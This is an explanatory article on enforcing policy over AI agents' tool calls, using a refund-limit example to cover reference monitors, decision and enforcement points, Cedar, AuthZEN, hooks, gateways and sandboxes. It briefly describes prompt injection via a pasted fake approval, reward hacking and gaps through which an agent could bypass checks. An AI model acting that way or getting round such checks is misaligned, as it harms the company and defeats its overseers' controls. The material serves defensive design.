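# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents: decision points, enforce and monitor modes, and the limits set by credentials

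## Agents, credentials and the need for a check outside the model

Runtime policy enforcement means checking each action an AI agent proposes against a set of rules before the action takes effect. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, such as searching a database, sending an email, changing a file or moving money. The check can allow the action, refuse it, change it or pass it to a person. Security engineers have worked on such checks since the 1970s, but having a language model choose the action is new, and the model's choice depends on whatever text reaches it.

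Agents can also reach far more software than they could two years ago. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. A growing share of those tools change something in the world rather than only fetching information.

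Suppose a company allows its customer-support agent to refund a customer less than $500 without approval. The agent's program makes refunds using a key to the company's account at a payment service. The key permits 40 operations, but the job needs only 6: the refund and some lookups of customers and past payments. The other 34 include payouts, which send money from the company's balance to a bank account. The refund operation is also broader than the job requires, because the payment service would process a refund of $1,800.

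The numbers are illustrative, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. The payments company Stripe warns customers in *Restricted API keys* that any person, agent or system with their secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts.

### From a message to a refund

A language model cannot refund anybody. It can produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, query, command or service outside the model. The surrounding program does the rest. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers that happens to list refunds among its examples, breaks the exchange into five steps, and the support agent would go through them roughly like this:

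1. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $180 order. The program sends her message to the model, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call. It names the refund tool and fills in the arguments, here a payment number and the amount, 180.
3. The program reads the call, attaches the payment key and sends the request to the payment service. The service recognises the key and makes the refund.
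4. The program passes the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or produces another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour: the model "never runs anything on its own", and it receives only a tool's description and result, never the code behind it. The program can therefore hold the key without showing it to the model. This is good practice and protects the key from being copied into a chat window, but it doesn't limit how the agent uses the key, because the program attaches it to whatever call the model produces.

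A check belongs between the second step and the third, after the model has proposed an action and before it is carried out. Not every tool lets the developer check at that point. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response.

Developers can apply some control even earlier, when they define the tool. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer has selected an order from a menu, the refund tool should not take an order number as an argument. The code should supply it, so that the model cannot refund the wrong order. The amount is harder to remove because partial refunds are routine.

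Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. This definition rightly includes lookups as well as payments, because a support agent that reads out one customer's address to another has done damage even if it spent no money.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

The payment key is a credential, which is a key, token or role that a system accepts as proof that a caller may act. Accepting the key in the third step involves two different questions, and much of the difficulty with agents comes from treating them as one.

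Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether the caller may take a particular action. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define the first as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and the second as granting a principal access. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, which makes it the unit a system can hold accountable. For agents, it helps to broaden the term to cover any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority an action draws on.

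A request on a time-sharing computer in 1975 usually had one such principal behind it, the user at the terminal, but an agent's tool call may have several. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it delegates to, and the service that receives the call. In the refund case, the customer asks, the company owns the account and sets the $500 limit, the agent chooses the call, and the payment service moves the money. The key identifies only the company's account and carries no information about which customer asked, what she asked for, or what the company had told the agent it could do.

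A fixed API key, the kind of secret string that most online services issue to programs, also does not prove that the agent sent the request. Surapani and colleagues class it as a bearer secret, which means that anyone who holds it can use it and the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one.

The payment service does perform some authorization of its own. According to Stripe's *API keys*, the company uses a key both to authenticate a request and to determine which resources the request can reach. But this second check is only as fine as the settings on the key. On Stripe's restricted keys the owner sets each type of resource to None, Read or Write. A rule such as "refunds, but only below $500" does not fit into those three levels. (Stripe has a separate mechanism, for keys that the owner marks as belonging to an agent, which holds refunds and other sensitive actions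 until a human reviewer approves them.)

Now suppose the agent requests a refund of $1,800. Authentication succeeds because the key is genuine, and the payment service authorizes the request because the key covers refunds. No component has malfunctioned, but the money goes out against the company's rule because no component that could stop the payment had been given the rule.

### What computer security worked out in the 1970s

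The idea that some component should hold such a rule and apply it every time comes from a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The report dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Anderson's panel considered defences against outsiders largely adequate, but nobody could stop a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs and search for flaws. The operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and most of that code had unrestricted access to the machine's memory, so one mistake anywhere in it could give an attacker access to everything on the machine.

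Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with what the user behind the program may do, including whether the user may only read the thing or also change it. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- The system must always invoke it. Anderson applied this to every program, the operating system included.
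- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, nobody can vouch for its decisions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct.

Anderson also insisted that the restriction cover any program running on a user's behalf, as well as the programs a user writes. An agent runs on a user's behalf, so the report still seems relevant even though it is about Air Force mainframes.

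Saltzer and Schroeder turned this line of thought into general design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It follows, they wrote, that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result whenever someone's authority changes. If a manager lowers the refund limit to $200 at noon, a morning approval for a larger refund is no longer valid. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

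Mediation means checking each action before it is carried out. Least privilege means limiting the agent's authority, which matters when the check has a gap or a rule is wrong. The company in the example does neither. Nothing checks the amount of a refund, and the key allows 34 operations the agent doesn't need.

Anderson's monitor is not a perfect fit for agents. It had the fairly simple job of checking whether a given user could read or write a given file. Whether a refund is proper may depend on the amount, the customer's history, what the agent has already paid out today and whether the complaint is true. Each of these facts makes a check larger and harder to test, so making the check more accurate about the business makes the third requirement harder to meet. Anderson also made clear that the mechanism only contains programs. Somebody still has to decide who may do what and write those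 rules down correctly.

### Why an instruction in the prompt does not enforce anything

The easiest place to put the $500 rule is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Most developers will start there, and OpenAI's guide recommends using the system prompt to describe when to use each tool and when not to. The instruction "Never refund $500 or more" will probably work in the great majority of conversations.

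The sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes its output, which makes a call for $1,800 much less likely. But no code compares 1,800 with 500, so if the model produces the call anyway, the program attaches the key and sends it.

The customer's words go into the same computation. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they write text in a message, web page or document so that the model treats it as an instruction. A customer could paste in what looks like a supervisor's approval for the full $1,800. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, states that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. SQL injection is an older attack on databases that developers know how to prevent. ITPro, in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection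 risks*, quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way. The agency prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it.

A prompt does badly by Anderson's standards. Anyone who can add text to the conversation can interfere with its effect, and the large language model that interprets it is far from small enough to analyse.

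Developers have built this distinction into agent products. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

Surapani and colleagues give two more arguments for a check outside the model. First, a model that declines to make a refund leaves no record of a policy decision, so an auditor can examine only the conversation. Second, developers train agents towards measurable goals that only approximate what they want, and agents sometimes learn to meet the measure while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. A support agent rewarded in training for satisfying customers might well learn to give generous refunds, which is a reason to keep the refund limit outside the model being trained.

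Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, though they give no figures for the size of the reduction. One method teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above text from users and tools, and another trains it to prefer secure responses over insecure ones. Surapani and colleagues regard training as a useful first filter, with the external check as the authority.

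Suppose the agent makes 10,000 refund calls a month and one in a thousand is over the limit. A check that reads the amount in every call stops all ten oversized refunds, whatever text led to them. If better training reduces the rate to one in ten thousand, the check has only one call to stop, so fewer conversations are derailed and a supervisor has less to review. Without the check, one oversized refund would still go through each month, even with the better training and only ordinary customers. An average rate is a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who discovers a wording that works can use it again the same day.

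Training and prompts also matter for mistakes that a limit on the refund amount would not catch. For example, the limit allows a $400 refund for a double charge that never happened. Catching this mistake requires checking the payment record and judging the complaint, and in this company the model does both.

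## How a policy decision point reaches a decision

A policy decision point evaluates a proposed action against the rules and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the action and carries out that decision. When the support agent proposes a refund of $1,800, the decision point compares the amount with the $500 limit and returns a refusal, and the enforcement point stops the request before it reaches the payment service. One program can do both jobs, and in a small company it probably will. Distinguishing them is still useful because they fail in different ways. A decision point with a wrong rule approves a bad refund, while a faulty enforcement point can let through a refund that the decision point refused.

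### The parts of a policy system

The division is older than language models. XACML, a standard for writing access rules that the industry body OASIS first ratified in 2003, builds its whole architecture on it. Most of the names come from a still earlier internet document, RFC 2904. XACML remains in development, and OASIS published a draft of version 4.0 in February 2026. Its main components would divide the work on a refund like this:

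| Component | Job | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration point | The place where people write and manage policies | A manager sets the limit at $500 |
| Policy information point | Supplies the facts, called attributes, that the rules refer to | The payment records show two charges of $180 |
| Policy decision point | Evaluates the request using the policies and attributes | Compares the amount with the limit |
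| Policy enforcement point | Intercepts the request, asks for a decision and acts on it | Forwards the refund or returns an error |

This arrangement lets the manager change the limit without changing the agent's code, and it lets several agents share one set of rules. But a correct rule gives a wrong answer when an attribute is wrong. If the payment records are an hour out of date, the decision point will approve a refund that a human colleague has already made.

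NIST, the US standards institute, adopted the same division in its 2020 guide to zero-trust architecture, Special Publication 800-207, and credits XACML for some of the concepts. A zero-trust system does not grant access merely because a request comes from inside the company network or from someone who logged in earlier. NIST splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which tells the enforcement point to open or close a connection. The administrator may also issue a credential for that session. The engine combines the written rules with identity records, activity logs, the condition of the requesting device and reports of new attacks, using a process NIST calls the trust algorithm.

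A policy decision point has to evaluate each call and its arguments, because a support agent might look up an order, refund $120 and then attempt a payout over the same connection. Allowing or blocking the whole connection is too coarse to treat these calls differently.

### One refund through a published algorithm

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, set out a complete procedure for this in sixteen lines of pseudocode. It works for any program that calls tools, whether or not a language model is behind it. The core is a function that they write as

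d = EVALUATE(Π, c, S)

Here c is the proposed call, Π is the set of policies and S is the runtime state, meaning the budgets used so far and the history of earlier calls. The call consists of the tool's name, its arguments, the context (such as the working folder or the environment), a budget and some metadata. The result d is one of four outcomes: allow, deny, require approval or transform. A transformation changes the call or its output. The decision point also returns a reason and a hint for the developer about how to fix the call.

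Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a system for running agents under the control of a host program, would also base the decision on where a tool came from and whether the user has consented. For example, a refund tool that the company wrote itself deserves more trust than one that came with a downloaded plugin.

Suppose a customer asks for $900 back for a broken sofa, which is over the agent's limit and so needs a supervisor. Under Sigdel and Baral's procedure, the call would proceed as follows:

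1. The enforcement point intercepts the call. The decision point evaluates it and returns "require approval".
2. The enforcement point logs the decision.
3. It asks the supervisor. If she refuses, the agent receives an error and the procedure ends. A plain denial would have ended it here too, without troubling her.
4. If she approves, the enforcement point applies any transformation, for example by deleting a card number that the model copied into the refund's note field.
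5. It sends the call to the payment service.
6. It redacts the output, removing secrets before the model can read them.
7. It updates the state, adding this call to the history and to the budgets used.
8. It logs the outcome and returns the redacted output to the agent.

The log entry is written before the payment is made, so a record of the decision survives even if the program crashes halfway through. A denied call ends before the step that updates the state, so refusals appear in the log but do not count towards any budget. An agent that tried 50 forbidden payouts would leave 50 log entries, and its 51st attempt would be checked against the same rules as the first. A company that wants repeated refusals to suspend the agent has to build that in itself.

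The procedure evaluates the call once, before waiting for the supervisor's approval, so the result may be out of date by the time the call executes. If she answers two hours later and a colleague has meanwhile refunded the same order by hand, the company may pay twice. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the results of earlier checks applies here, and the obvious remedy is to evaluate the call again after she approves it. She also approves the call before the enforcement point transforms it, so the call that runs may differ from the one she read.

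Transformation should be used sparingly. Deleting a card number from a note is harmless. Cutting a $900 refund to $499 might satisfy a refund limit, but no one requested that amount, and the model may already have promised the customer the full $900. A refusal with a reason is usually better, since the agent can then propose something else or explain the limit to the customer.

#### Scores and fixed limits

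Sigdel and Baral decide which calls need approval partly by adding up a risk score:

R = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)

Each r rates the risk of one aspect of the call, each w is the weight the policy's author gives that aspect, and the call needs approval when R reaches a threshold τ.

A score is a poor substitute for a fixed limit, although it can do things that a limit cannot. Suppose the company replaced its $500 limit with a score that weights the risk of the tool at 0.4, the amount at 0.4 and the account at 0.2, and sent refunds to the supervisor above a threshold of 0.7. The refund tool has a risk of 0.5, and the risk of the amount rises to a maximum of 1 at $500. A $400 refund (0.8) to a brand-new account (1.0) scores 0.20 + 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.72 and goes to the supervisor. An $1,800 refund (1.0) to a customer of ten years (0.1) scores 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.62 and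 goes through without review, because the customer's good history offsets the size of the payment. A company that wants a firm limit should write it as a rule and use the score for cases below it.

#### What the tests found

Sigdel and Baral tested five levels of policy, with 45 runs at each level. They replayed sequences of calls to simulated tools and altered some of the calls to make them unsafe. Checking that arguments had the right type stopped none of the unsafe calls. Adding lists of permitted and forbidden tools stopped none either. Adding limits on argument values and on the number and cost of calls stopped 60%. Approvals and redaction raised the figure to 68%, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few runs.

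In the refund case, the tool is on the permitted list and 1,800 is a valid number, so only a rule about the size of the amount can stop the call.

The stricter policies also reduced the share of runs that finished within budget and without a violation, from 36% with no policy to 13% with the limits and 7% (3 of 45 runs) with approvals added. The last figure is probably too low for a real agent, because a replayed sequence contains no model that could read a refusal and try a permitted call instead. The redaction detector found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of the items it flagged was a secret.

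### Cedar's rules and the refund limit

A decision point also needs a way to combine its rules, since several may apply to one call and disagree, or none may apply. XACML lets the policy's author choose among combining algorithms, and its decision point can return "not applicable" or "indeterminate" as well as permit or deny. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, has a single combining method and returns only allow or deny.

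Each Cedar policy begins with the word "permit" or "forbid". It then specifies a principal, an action and a resource, and it may add conditions. A request receives its decision as follows:

- If any forbid policy matches, the decision is Deny.
- If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy does, the decision is Allow.
- If nothing matches, the decision is Deny. This is default deny.

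The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. AWS engineers have used automated reasoning to prove this for Cedar's authorizer, and to prove that it denies requests by default and that forbid policies override permit policies. A manager reading a set of policies therefore doesn't have to work out which one runs first.

AWS's *Policy Overview*, which documents the policy feature of its agent service AgentCore, happens to use a refund limit of $500 as its example. A simplified set of policies for the support agent could look like this:

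```
// 1. Refunds below $500
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Account::"shop"
) when { context.input.amount < 500 };

// 2. Lookups
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action in [Action::"find_customer", Action::"find_payment"],
  resource == Account::"shop"
);

// 3. No refund on a payment that the customer's bank is reversing
forbid (
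  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.payment.disputed };
```

The third policy covers customers who have already disputed the charge with their bank. If the bank reverses the charge and the company also refunds it, the customer gets the money back twice.

A refund of $120 on an undisputed payment matches policy 1, because 120 is less than 500, but not policy 3, so the decision is Allow. If the customer has disputed the payment, both policies match and the decision is Deny, because a forbid policy overrides a permit policy.

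For a refund of $900, the condition in policy 1 is false. Policy 2 concerns other actions, and policy 3 does not match an undisputed payment. No policy matches, so the decision is Deny.

Finally, suppose the agent attempts a payout to a bank account. None of the policies mentions payouts, so the decision is again Deny. Provided the calls pass through the enforcement point, default deny blocks all 34 operations the agent doesn't need, and nobody has to list them.

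Cedar's documentation distinguishes an implicit deny, where no permit policy matches the request, from an explicit deny, where a forbid policy matches it. The agent gets the same answer either way, but the difference may matter to the company. With an implicit deny, the list of policies that determined the decision is empty, so the log cannot show whether somebody chose to prohibit $900 refunds or nobody thought about them. An implicit deny also no longer applies once someone adds a permit that matches the request. If a colleague later lets all agents make refunds during a holiday sale, the $900 refund will go through unless a policy forbids refunds of $500 or more.

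Such a forbid would also block a refund that a supervisor had approved, because Cedar has no third outcome for approval. The company can instead treat the approval as an attribute. It forbids refunds of $500 or more unless the context contains a supervisor's approval, and adds a permit for refunds that have one. After the supervisor approves, the program resubmits the request with the approval attached. This second evaluation also solves the timing problem, since it uses the current rules and facts.

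#### Where the values come from

In AgentCore, the principal comes from a signed token that identifies the caller, the action from the tool's name, and the resource from the gateway that receives the call. The context contains the tool's arguments, which the model writes, including the amount that the rule checks. This doesn't weaken the check here, because the payment service pays the customer that same amount.

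The program, however, has to fetch the dispute status from the payment records. If the model supplied it as an argument, the value would rest only on the model's own output or a customer's claim, and either could be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a policy's result depends only on the request it receives, so the program also has to fetch the supervisor's approval and a running total of the day's refunds and include them in the request.

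A missing value can cause Cedar to allow a request that a policy was meant to forbid. If the program forgets to include the dispute status, policy 3 produces an error instead of a match. Cedar reports the error in its diagnostics, but a forbid that fails this way does not block anything, so policy 1 still allows the refund. It is safer to put the requirement into the permit, so that policy 1 allows refunds below $500 only on undisputed payments. If the status is missing, the permit then fails and the refund is denied.

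Numbers and dates can cause smaller problems. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so a program must express $119.99 either with Cedar's decimal type or in cents. If the program switches to cents and nobody updates the rule, a $500 limit becomes $5. AgentCore's version of Cedar also lacks date comparisons, so the program must first calculate the number of days for a rule such as "within 30 days of purchase".

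### A rule engine or a language model as the decider

A company might want to avoid this work by having a second language model read the policy in plain English and judge each call. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) compared the two approaches in *ToolGuardian* by putting the same policy into three forms: a set of logic rules for an automatic solver, a hand-written Python program, and a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model. All three received the same structured facts about the tools and the task, and judged 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with several steps.

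All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake warn against concluding much from this, because the catalogue of scenarios is small and "co-designed with the policy rules". A perfect score shows that each version implements the policy its writers intended, but it is little evidence of how the version would handle situations they did not foresee.

When the researchers removed the explicit rules, the table of risky combinations and the fixed list of reasons from the model's prompt, its accuracy fell to 75%, even though it had all the same facts. It wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one. The published scores imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios called for a refusal, so the model blocked four of the six legitimate ones. Without detailed rules, it was only slightly more accurate than a system that refused everything, which would have scored 70%.

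The Python program also needed a complete set of rules. Without the rules about combinations of actions, it still judged every individual call correctly but allowed four multi-step scenarios that it should have blocked.

The quality of the facts mattered at least as much as the choice of decider. In a separate test, the three versions decided whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. All three were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, when given only the tools' descriptions, and 88% of the time when given records of what the tools did at runtime.

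#### Repeatability

A rule engine gives the same decision whenever it receives the same policy, call and state, so an auditor can replay past refusals and a developer can test a rule change against old calls. Ravindran and Deochake reduce variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero, but they still classify its decisions as non-deterministic. This is a drawback for a fixed limit like $500, because two customers who ask for the same refund in the same circumstances should get the same answer.

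Repeatable decisions can still be wrong. If a manager mistypes a $500 refund limit as $5,000, the engine will allow a $4,000 refund every time. Ravindran and Deochake likewise describe their own logic rules as an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete.

#### Cost

The language model read an average of 2,748 tokens, or word fragments, and wrote 586 for each runtime decision. At the 10,000 refund calls a month assumed earlier, that is about 33 million tokens, plus more for every lookup. The solver's running cost was negligible in comparison, but people first had to define the vocabulary, write the rules and exceptions, and check the results. This takes little work for a company with one simple limit, but a company with hundreds of exceptions may be tempted to use the model instead.

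#### Ambiguous language

A rule engine cannot apply an instruction such as "be generous with loyal customers who have had a bad experience" until somebody defines "loyal", "bad" and "generous", preferably in numbers. A language model can apply the instruction as written. But if the model reads the customer's complaint to judge how bad the experience was, the customer can try to persuade it, just as they can with the agent itself. In the ToolGuardian tests, the model received structured facts rather than raw text of this kind.

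A model can draft the rules without deciding each call. In AWS's AgentCore, a developer can describe a rule in English, and the service translates it into candidate Cedar policies. The service checks these against the tool definitions and uses automated reasoning to flag policies that permit too much or too little. A person can see and correct any misreading of the English before a policy takes effect, after which the rule engine decides the calls.

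Some judgments can't be written as rules. For these, the company can run a model after the rule engine. The model can send a suspicious refund to a supervisor, but it can never approve a refund that the rules block. If someone manipulates the model, the company loses this extra check, but the $500 limit still applies.

### AuthZEN as a common interface

Companies that buy an agent platform and a decision point from different suppliers need the two to exchange requests and answers. OpenID AuthZEN attempts to standardise that exchange. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, January 2026) reports that members of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains open standards for digital identity, approved AuthZEN's first version as a final specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions.

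Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a request with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the sofa refund, the enforcement point could send:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "amount": 900 } },
  "resource": { "type": "payment", "id": "4821" },
  "context":  { "disputed": false }
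}
```

The decision is either true or false, and if it is false, the enforcement point must block the action. The specification doesn't prescribe a policy language, so the decision point can use Cedar, XACML or something else. The company could replace the decision point without rewriting the agent platform, as long as the new one supports the same names and attributes.

A response can carry additional information, such as the reason for a refusal or a condition on an approval. The specification does not define what this information means. If an enforcement point receives "true" with an instruction it doesn't understand, it may, but need not, reject the decision. The call could therefore run without the enforcement point following an instruction to hide the customer's card number. A draft extension for obligations would prevent this by requiring the enforcement point to perform every action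 attached to a decision.

The final version also does not settle how to turn an agent's tool call into a request. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposed a mapping for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* presents a later version, with an example that takes the customer and case numbers from the tool's arguments and the agent's identity from its access token. The mapping deserves as much care as the policy, because if it took the agent's identity from an argument, the model could supply the identity of a different agent with a higher refund limit.

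According to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*, the tool mapping, the obligations extension and an approvals extension are still working group drafts. The approvals draft keeps the true or false decision and adds a marker for refusals that a person could lift. For the $900 refund, the decision point would return false and indicate that the enforcement point may request approval. The enforcement point would then submit that request and wait. In one mode of the draft, it asks for a new decision after the supervisor approves, and the refund stays refused unless that decision is true.

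## Where the decision is enforced

An enforcement point can stop only the requests that pass through it. A company can put one inside the agent's program, at a gateway between the program and its tools, in the operating system the program runs on, or in the service that carries out the action. The position determines which facts the check can use, which actions reach it, and whether the agent's own process could alter it.

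| Placement | Information available to the check | What it does not cover | Could the agent's process alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's program | The tool call, its arguments and the conversation | Anything the program does without calling the hook | Possibly, if the agent can run code or change files there |
| Gateway | The tool call, its arguments and the caller's identity | Requests that take another route | No, unless the agent's credentials let it edit the policies |
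| Operating-system sandbox | Files, system calls, network destinations and sometimes the type of request | What other machines do with a permitted request | Not without a flaw in the sandbox or the operating system |
| Target service | The credential, the request and the service's own records | Actions on any other service | No, unless the credential covers the service's settings |

### A hook inside the agent's program

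A hook is code that a program runs at a set moment, in this case just before it executes a tool call. In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that uses such hooks (Microsoft, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, it uses extension points that agent frameworks already have, such as LangChain's callback handlers and the plugin system in Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't have to rewrite an existing agent.

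*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the toolkit as nine packages that a company can install separately. The policy engine receives each call, along with the context needed to evaluate it, before the call runs, and keeps no state of its own between calls. Another package sorts agents into four rings by a trust score. A new agent starts in the lowest ring, where it can only read, and needs a score of 400 out of 1,000 to use ordinary tools. At 900, an agent can modify policies. A company can change these settings, and probably should if it relies on the toolkit to limit refunds.

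A hook's main advantage is context. Microsoft has added a module called the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points where a policy can run, from the agent's startup to its shutdown. For a refund, a policy could check the customer's message before the model reads it, the amount before the refund tool runs, the payment service's response before it returns to the model, and the reply before the customer receives it. The program also gives the policy a snapshot of the session, which may include earlier calls, approvals and the sensitivity of what the agent has read. A policy can therefore block an email that would have been harmless before the agent opened another customer's record.

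The policy returns allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the agent's program must then act on that decision. The hook covers only what the program submits to it. When a tool runs a shell command, for example, the hook can inspect the command's text but not what the command does once it is running. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends containers and network policies underneath it.

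The hook also shares a process with the agent's program, so a tool that runs code or edits files on the same machine might be able to alter the hook. This risk is small for a support agent whose only tools are refunds and lookups, and much larger for a coding agent. The blog post by mosiddi describes running the engine in a separate container, called a sidecar, instead. That protects the engine and its rules, but if the agent's program still requests each decision and acts on it, the code that does so remains exposed.

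Even so, a hook enforces policy much more reliably than an instruction in the prompt. Microsoft reported a policy violation rate of 26.67% in an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which the agent had only written safety instructions. Microsoft says that evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and that this is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. For networks of agents that verify one another's identity, it expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction.

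### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate service that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway works this way and applies Cedar policies like those in the refund example. Its policy feature left its trial period in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* compares enforcement at a gateway with checks in each tool's code. Those checks are more robust than instructions to the model, but they become hard to audit as the number of tools grows. A gateway keeps the rules for all the agents and tools behind it in one place.

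It usually has access to less of the conversation than a hook does. AWS has narrowed this gap with a second policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier actions in the same session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions rules that require an approval before a transfer and rules that keep a running total under a budget. The support agent's company could use such a rule to cap the refunds in one conversation. A daily cap would still need a figure from the company's own records, because the history covers only one session.

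The gateway can also hide tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, AgentCore leaves out any that the policies would deny regardless of the arguments. The support agent's list would include the refund tool, which the rules sometimes allow, but not the payout tool, so the model would be less likely to propose a payout.

The agent's process can't alter a gateway that runs on separate infrastructure, as long as the agent's credentials don't permit changes to the policies. Coverage is weaker, because AWS promises enforcement only for tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If the support agent's program still holds the payment key and can reach the payment service directly, the gateway can't apply the $500 rule to requests sent that way.

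InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a design in which the agent has no credentials for the systems it changes. The agent submits a structured request, and the gateway checks its format and asks a separate decision point, the open-source Open Policy Agent, whether to allow it. If the request is approved, the gateway queues a job. A short-lived program picks up the job, runs it in an isolated environment and then deletes that environment. The published code is a demonstration of the pattern, and InfoQ acknowledges that these short-lived programs do not yet have narrowly limited permissions of their own.

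### A sandbox in the operating system

An operating-system sandbox limits what a program can do to files, other processes and the network, regardless of why the program is doing it. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell puts each agent in its own sandbox. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a central management service and a supervisor inside each sandbox. The management service, which NVIDIA calls a gateway, stores and distributes policies but does not check tool calls. The supervisor fetches the policy, applies the restrictions and then launches the agent as a restricted process.

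NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes four layers:

- **Files:** Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, limits which paths the agent can read or write.
- **Processes:** The agent runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights, and a filter blocks system calls that could help it escape.
- **Network:** Every connection goes through a proxy, which refuses any destination that the policy doesn't list. The proxy also checks which program opened the connection.
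- **Model calls:** OpenShell forwards requests to language models itself, so the agent never receives the model provider's key.

OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, so an operator has to create a new sandbox to change them. The network and model rules can change while the agent is running. All these rules also cover code the agent writes and processes it starts, which is where a hook is weakest. The agent's process can't lift the restrictions because the kernel and the supervisor enforce them from outside it.

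A sandbox, however, has little information about what an action means. Unless the operator turns on request inspection, the proxy checks the address, port and program, then relays the data without reading it. If all 40 operations of the payment service share one address, a rule based on these checks permits all of them or none. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains that with inspection, the supervisor can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service. Rules about a web request's method and path could likewise separate refunds from payouts if the operator sets them to block; by default they only log. They could not separate a $180 refund from a $1,800 one if the amount is in the request body.

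The sandbox also doesn't control what happens after a permitted request leaves it. The payment service runs outside the sandbox, and so do the tools that a model provider operates on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

### The target service

Every refund on the company's account goes through the payment service, whichever program requests it and by whatever route, so enforcing the decision there covers refunds more completely than enforcing it anywhere else. The service also has the best information about the payment, including the original charge and any earlier refunds.

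A service that enforces the decision doesn't have access to the agent's conversation. Microsoft points out that ordinary access control can establish whether a credential may call a resource, but not whether the call is still safe given everything the agent has accessed in the session. The company running the agent is also limited to the controls that the service's owner built, which is why it can't set the $500 limit on a restricted Stripe key.

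A company has more freedom with services it runs itself. It could build a small refund service, keep the payment key there and write the $500 limit into the code. The agent could then issue refunds only through that service. AWS's objection that scattered checks are hard to audit hardly matters for one limit on one operation, but at a company with 50 tools, a manager would have to read each tool's code to find out the current limits.

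### When no decision arrives

If the decision point crashes, loses its connection or doesn't respond within a time limit, the enforcement point has to act without a decision. It can fail open, which lets the action run, or fail closed, which blocks it.

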